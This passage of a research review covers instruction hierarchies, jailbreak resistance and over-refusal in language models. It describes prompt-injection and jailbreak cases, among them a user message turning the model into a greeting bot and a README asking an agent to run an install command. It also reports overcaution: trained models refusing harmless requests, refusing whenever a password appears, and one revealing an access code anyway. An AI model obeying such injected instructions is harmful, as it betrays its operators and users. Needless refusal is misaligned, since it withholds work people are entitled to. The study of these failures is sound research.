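Instruction training may also make a model too cautious. In *The Wrong Kind of Right*, Deng, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 2,032 pairs of questions about short passages. In one passage, two people want to babysit, and the parents distrust one of them for being a bad influence on their children. When asked whether this person was untrustworthy with children, GPT-5.5 said yes when the person was a man and no when she was a transgender woman, although the evidence was the same.

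The researchers call this misfired alignment. They took the pairs in which a model was right about the person outside the stereotyped group and counted how often it was wrong about the person in that group. The rate ranged from 4.7% in DeepSeek-R1 to 18.9% in GPT-5.4-nano and was zero for human annotators.

Some of these errors are probably ordinary inconsistency. GPT-5.4-nano made the reverse error, in which it was right only about the person in the stereotyped group, even more often (25.0%). The evidence for misfired alignment is stronger for GPT-5.4 (17.6%, compared with 6.4% for the reverse error) and Claude Opus 4.7 (10.7% and 3.6%). Of the 25 models, seven showed misfired alignment significantly more often than the reverse error, and six showed the reverse error significantly more often.

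To study the mechanism, Deng, Feng and colleagues began some questions with a reminder that "It is not okay to assume" the stereotype, which made the errors more common. They then examined 30 failures in each of three open models. In 50% to 97% of these failures, an intermediate layer favoured the correct "yes" before the final layer gave "no". Disabling ten attention heads corrected 83% of the failures in Llama-3.1-8B and 80% in Mistral-7B, but only 17% in Gemma-3-27B. With those heads disabled, the models still gave correct answers to 87% to 100% of the questions they had previously answered correctly.

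This looks close to P3, since the outcome changed while the model could still answer from the evidence. However, the right answer to every question was "yes", so disabling heads that favour "no" in general would also correct the failures without changing the other answers. Adding questions whose right answer is "no" would show whether these heads respond to stereotypes or just favour "no".

The comparison with base models has a similar problem. Misfired alignment rose from 1.3% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to 6.2% in the instruction-tuned version. But on questions about people outside the stereotyped group, the base model answered "yes" 98.4% of the time and the tuned model 67.9%. The tuned model's rate for the reverse error was also 6.2%. Instruction training seems to have made this model say "no" more often about everyone. In Gemma, misfired alignment rose from 4.6% to 6.3%. In Mistral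 it fell, but the researchers consider that result inconclusive because the base model was so bad at using the evidence.

Fine-tuning on harmless examples made models less cautious, while full instruction training may have made some of them more cautious. These results are compatible if training strengthens whatever behaviour its examples demonstrate. The Alpaca examples contained only answers, whereas developers of chat models usually include many examples of refusing or avoiding stereotypes.

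### Early layers or late ones?

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) seems to contradict the idea that safety depends on the last layers. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, one of which was to refuse 2,000 harmful requests, and compared the model before and after using a sparse autoencoder. This tool describes activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. Many of the features correspond to a recognizable topic or style.

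Chopra found the main directions in which training had changed the activations, added them to the original activations, and looked for features that switched on or off. For safety training, Chopra lists 30 such features in layer 7 of the 26-layer model and 10 in layer 22. No other task had more in layer 7 than in layer 22, so Chopra concluded that safety training disproportionately affects early layers.

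The counts of 30 features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22 come largely from the method, which appears to list ten features for each direction with an unusually large effect. Layer 7 therefore had three such directions and layer 22 had one. Only two of the 30 features in layer 7 concerned safety. A more direct comparison shows that safety training changed layer 22 more than layer 7, the opposite of what the counts suggest. The cosine similarity between the features before and after safety training was 0.71 in layer 22 and 0.90 in layer 7. Training on logic and on maths disturbed layer 7 about as much as safety training did, or slightly more.

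So Chopra's findings conflict little with those of Guo and colleagues about where the larger changes appear. The experiments also changed the model in opposite directions, since Chopra added refusals to a model that had already learned to refuse, while Guo and colleagues accidentally removed refusal.

Neither experiment shows which weights are responsible. A change in the early weights can affect the last layer's activations through the residual stream. Researchers could find out by building hybrids of the safe and damaged models. If a hybrid with the damaged model's early layers and the safe model's late layers refuses normally, the damage is in the late weights. If neither this hybrid nor its opposite refuses as reliably as the safe model, the damage is probably spread through the network, like the changes that reduce toxicity.

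## Training a model on conflicts themselves

Developers can create conflicts on purpose, decide the right outcome of each, and train a model to produce it, rather than leaving these outcomes to the side effects of ordinary fine-tuning. If the model learned a general rule this way, such as "the system prompt outranks the user", this would be the most direct way to change how it arbitrates.

A model could improve on the kind of conflict it was trained on without learning the rule. It might have memorized outcomes, become less willing to follow users in general, or learned a clue that happened to coincide with rank in the training data. For a decisive test, researchers would train the model on some kinds of conflict, test it on kinds it has never seen, and check that the solo baselines haven't moved. For example, they could train on conflicts about format, test on commands hidden in emails,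 and check that the model writes JSON and prose as readily as before when nothing opposes either. Success on new kinds of conflict would support P4, and steady baselines would support P3.

### Answering as if the instruction weren't there

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system messages above user messages, and both above text from websites and tools. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. In one example, the system message asks for the main verbs in a text, and the user writes that the model is now a greeting bot and must output a greeting. The correct answer is "are, output",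 the main verbs in the user's message.

The researchers left jailbreaks out of the training data, yet the model's resistance to them rose by over 30%. The model also refused some harmless requests, so part of the gain may have come from a stronger tendency to refuse.

### Clues that stand in for rank

Attacks in such data always come from the lower-ranked source. A model could therefore learn to resist sentences that sound like attacks, whoever wrote them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested this on a GPT-3.5 model that they had trained on data built with the same method. The system prompt told the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice. The researchers then added a sentence cancelling these limits, either to the user's message, where the model should ignore it, or to the system prompt, where it has the developer's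 authority. The trained model refused 99.8% of the time in the first case and 99.2% in the second, while the untrained model refused 100% and 74% of the time. Training had made the model less sensitive to the source of the sentence. (The test used only 50 prompts, and a system prompt that sets a limit and then cancels it is an odd one.)

To find out what models learn instead, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples without any attacks. In each example, the user's text made sense both as material for the system prompt's task and as an instruction. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's replies hardly changed. It had apparently learned which tasks tend to appear in system prompts. Adding swapped examples to the training data removed this clue, and the model then resisted 72% of hijacking attempts, up from 33%.

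The retrained model relied on another clue, closeness to the start of the text, to decide which instruction to obey. The important instruction is usually at the start, but not always. The model resisted a simple attack every time when the key instruction came first, but less than half the time when a general remark such as "You are an AI assistant" came before it. Putting blank tokens in the same place also weakened its resistance, as did changing only the numbers that encode each token's position.

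One remedy is to make the role itself harder to miss. Wang and colleagues left a gap of several hundred in the position numbers between the system's tokens and the user's, which helped against most of the attacks they tried. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) goes further and adds a learned vector for the level of authority to every token:

final vector = token vector + authority vector

Each token then carries the mark regardless of its position. But Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without these vectors and concluded that the vectors mainly affect how readily the model refuses, rather than how accurately it resolves conflicts. The vectors therefore change the strength of one tendency, refusal, more than they change how the model chooses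 between conflicting tendencies.

### Rewarding the model for reasoning about rank

In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) had models work out in writing which instruction ranks higher before answering. Each of their 7,192 training prompts contains a system rule that a program can check, such as highlighting at least eight sections. In half of the prompts, Claude 4 Sonnet rewrote the user's message to conflict with the rule, for instance by asking for no special formatting. Reinforcement learning then rewarded answers that obeyed the rule, so nobody had to write example reasoning for the model to imitate.

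The results for Qwen3-8B include two comparisons, one with training on compatible instructions only and one with written reasoning switched off in both training and testing. The last two columns concern requests from WildJailbreak, with safety rules in the system prompt:

| Version of the model | Compatible instructions | Conflicting instructions | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
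|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to reason about rank, no training | 89.0% | 46.5% | 64.1% | 99.2% |
| Trained on compatible instructions only | 88.5% | 54.0% | 58.0% | 99.6% |
| Trained on both kinds | 89.9% | 63.5% | 41.3% | 97.6% |
| Trained on both kinds, no written reasoning | 57.0% | 45.3% | 27.6% | 77.6% |

Training on both kinds comes fairly close to passing the decisive test. Far fewer jailbreaks succeeded, even though the training data contained nothing about safety, and the score on compatible instructions held steady. However, training without any conflicts produced 7.5 of the 17 points gained on conflicting instructions, presumably by strengthening the model's tendency to follow system rules without teaching it a new way to choose between instructions.

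The version without written reasoning let through the fewest jailbreaks but refused over a fifth of the harmless requests. Training raised its score on conflicting instructions from a baseline of 25.1% but lowered its score on compatible ones from 78.8%. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, answered only 12.8% of harmless requests after the same training.

Some models need little training to apply the rule. When Zheng and colleagues added a few sentences to the prompt telling the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to reason about rank and give the system prompt priority, its score on conflicts rose from 71.1% to 91.0% with no change to the weights. Training added only another 1.5 points. The score on compatible instructions barely moved (93.6% to 94.3%). This pattern resembles P3, but the added sentences may also have strengthened the tendency to follow the system prompt. The score on compatible instructions could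 hide that effect because it started above 90% and had little room to rise.

OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on harder conflicts in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026). An attacking model wrote the lower-ranked message, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it. The tasks themselves were easy, such as including the word "kiwi", so that a failure would reflect the conflict and not a lack of skill. The share of conflicts that the model handled correctly rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, averaged over 16 tests, many of them unlike the training tasks.

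The gain was uneven across the ranking. In one set of conversations, the score rose from 84% to 95% when system and user messages conflicted, and from 83% to 95% when developer and user messages did. It stayed at 86% when system and developer messages conflicted. A model that had learned the whole ranking should have improved there too. GPT-5-Mini may have learned mostly to give user messages less weight.

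Guo and colleagues also found that a model can learn to refuse whenever a password appears. They therefore added tasks in which the system prompt says the password isn't confidential and refusing counts as a failure. Judged on conflicts alone, the model trained without these tasks looks slightly better (95.7% versus 94.1%), but it scored much lower on tests for needless refusal (83.1% versus 95.0%).

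### Training on one kind of conflict and testing on others

Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, come closest to the decisive test. They divide a task into goals and constraints. If the task is to summarize a paper in exactly three bullets, for example, the goal is to summarize and the constraint is to use three bullets. They found no conflicts between two goals in the training sets that OpenAI and NVIDIA had published, so they built a set made up entirely of such conflicts.

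Each example pairs a system message with a user message, each containing an instruction to transform the other. The system message might ask the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user message asks it to swap upper and lower case throughout the system message. The right answer is the user's message inside tags, and the wrong one is the system message with its case swapped. A program can generate both answers by carrying out the two operations. The 99 operations give 99 × 98 = 9,702 ordered pairs, of which 9,544 were usable. The researchers trained two models on the usable pairs with DPO.

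The tests were quite different from the training data. They covered application rules, attempts to get at protected information and commands hidden in tool results, in up to six languages. The score was

conflict resistance = performance with the conflict / performance without it

so a model that succeeds at 80% of tasks normally and 40% under conflict scores 50%. Average resistance rose by 34.3 points in Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 in Gemma4-12B. In one case, an agent was to analyse a software repository whose README file asked for an installation command. Before training, Qwen tried to run the command. Afterwards it summarized the repository and asked first.

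Averaged over eight tests, performance without conflicts rose by 1.7 points in Qwen and fell by 1.1 in Gemma. This is better evidence for P4, at least among instruction conflicts, than the probes that failed to transfer between categories. It is weaker evidence for P3, because an average of accuracies could hide a moderate loss in the tendency to follow users. In some tests the trained models did better with a conflict than without one, which suggests they had become too ready to disregard the lower-ranked message.

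The model may also have learned the shortcuts that Wang and colleagues found. Almost every pair of operations appears in both arrangements, so it can't learn that certain tasks belong to the system message. But the system message always comes first in training, and higher-ranked messages usually come first in such tests too. Chen and colleagues say the model learns to treat the higher-ranked instruction as a function and the lower-ranked one as its input. It might instead treat the earliest instruction as the function. Inserting general remarks before the system's instruction, as Wang and colleagues did, would help distinguish these two explanations.

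### Consistency training

Training can also teach a model to disregard whatever creates the conflict. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) started with requests that a model refused when they were asked plainly but answered inside a jailbreak. They recorded each refusal and trained the model to give it to the jailbreak version too. Because the training answers come from the model itself, developers don't have to write new ones whenever their policies change.

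After training, the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash on one test set fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. The model also refused more harmless requests that merely look harmful. The share it answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9% in one set and from 98.1% to 73.1% in another, though each of these sets contains only about a hundred requests. Every training example ended in a refusal, so a stronger general tendency to refuse could explain both changes. The researchers expect that adding examples of harmless requests with helpful answers would reduce the needless refusals.

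The same method gave a cleaner result for sycophancy, where the distraction is a wrong answer that the user suggests. Gemma 3 4B avoided the suggested answer 74.0% of the time after training, up from 62.1%, and its accuracy on questions without a suggestion stayed at about 66%. As with JuICE, the results lack a baseline, in this case a test of whether the model still uses the user's opinion when it has no answer of its own.

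Irpan and colleagues also tried training the activations instead of the replies. This version minimizes the average of

‖h(with distraction) − h(without distraction)‖²

where h is the activations at a given layer and token. It worked about as well against sycophancy, but much less well against jailbreaks, where it usually caused fewer needless refusals. When the researchers trained only the replies of Gemma 3 4B, the activations for the two versions of a prompt moved further apart, although the replies became more alike. The model hadn't stopped registering the user's suggestion, then. The suggestion may still compete and lose, or it may no longer activate any tendency to agree. Removing it from the activations and measuring the margin would show which.

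### More levels than roles

The system, developer, user and tool roles are too few for an agent that takes orders from several people, files and other agents. Five levels already give ten pairs that can conflict, and twelve give 66. Bolliger and Jäger trained on all ten pairs and required a larger margin for more serious violations. They added an offset to DPO, so that the right answer has to gain more on the wrong one:

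offset = 0.3 × (j − i) × (4 − i)

Here i is the level of the instruction that should win, and j is the level of the one that should lose. Levels run from 0 for the platform's rules to 4 for tool output. The offset is 4.8 when tool output conflicts with a platform rule and 0.3 when tool output conflicts with a user's instruction. Compared with ordinary DPO, the model followed the ranking more often and refused needlessly half as often.

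Such a ranking is still fixed in training. Zhang and colleagues instead wrote a rank beside each instruction in the prompt and told models to follow the higher-ranked one. They describe jailbreaks as conflicts between instructions. Their 853 tasks have up to 12 levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model they tested in early 2026, passed 42.7%, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels.

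These figures understate how well the models resolve individual conflicts, because a single mistake fails the whole task. A model that got each of six style rules right 86% of the time would pass only about 40% of tasks. The models' sensitivity to details that should be irrelevant is more telling. Changing the numbers slightly while keeping their order reversed GPT-5.4's result on 16.4% of the coding tasks. A process that only compared ranks would not be affected, though some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the coding tasks with no reasoning and 60.9% with the most, so much of its ability to apply an unfamiliar ranking seems to come from the written reasoning.

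### Rankings and reasons

A ranking settles a conflict only if the instructions have different ranks, so it doesn't help when someone asks for an honest opinion of a bad wedding poem. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains a model to recall the relevant safety policy and apply it. Developers collect reasoning and answers from a model that has the policy in its prompt, then train on them with the policy removed. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that comply with the policy. Zheng and colleagues object that this ties the model to a fixed set of safety categories, whereas a model that can rank instructions can take new rules from its system prompt.

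OpenAI's guidance has since moved away from detailed rules. The October 2026 Model Spec keeps firm limits but drops much of the detailed advice on style. OpenAI argues that more capable models meet more situations that no instruction covers, and need judgment there. The foundation of the spec is faithfulness to human intent, and its other four values are harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI treats instructions as normally the best evidence of what people want. It is also exploring ways to train models on why the principles matter.

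None of these experiments tests whether reasons transfer better than rankings. Zheng and colleagues showed that reasoning during training helps, but their models reasoned about which instruction ranked higher, not about why it should. A direct comparison would train two copies of a model on the same conflicts. One would learn only that developers outrank users, and the other would also learn the reasons, for instance that developers answer for the product and may know of risks that users can't see. Researchers would then test both on conflicts that the ranking doesn't settle, such as honesty against kindness, and check the solo baselines of each. They would have to score the models' behavior as well as their reasoning, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 could reason correctly that it must not reveal an access code and then reveal it.
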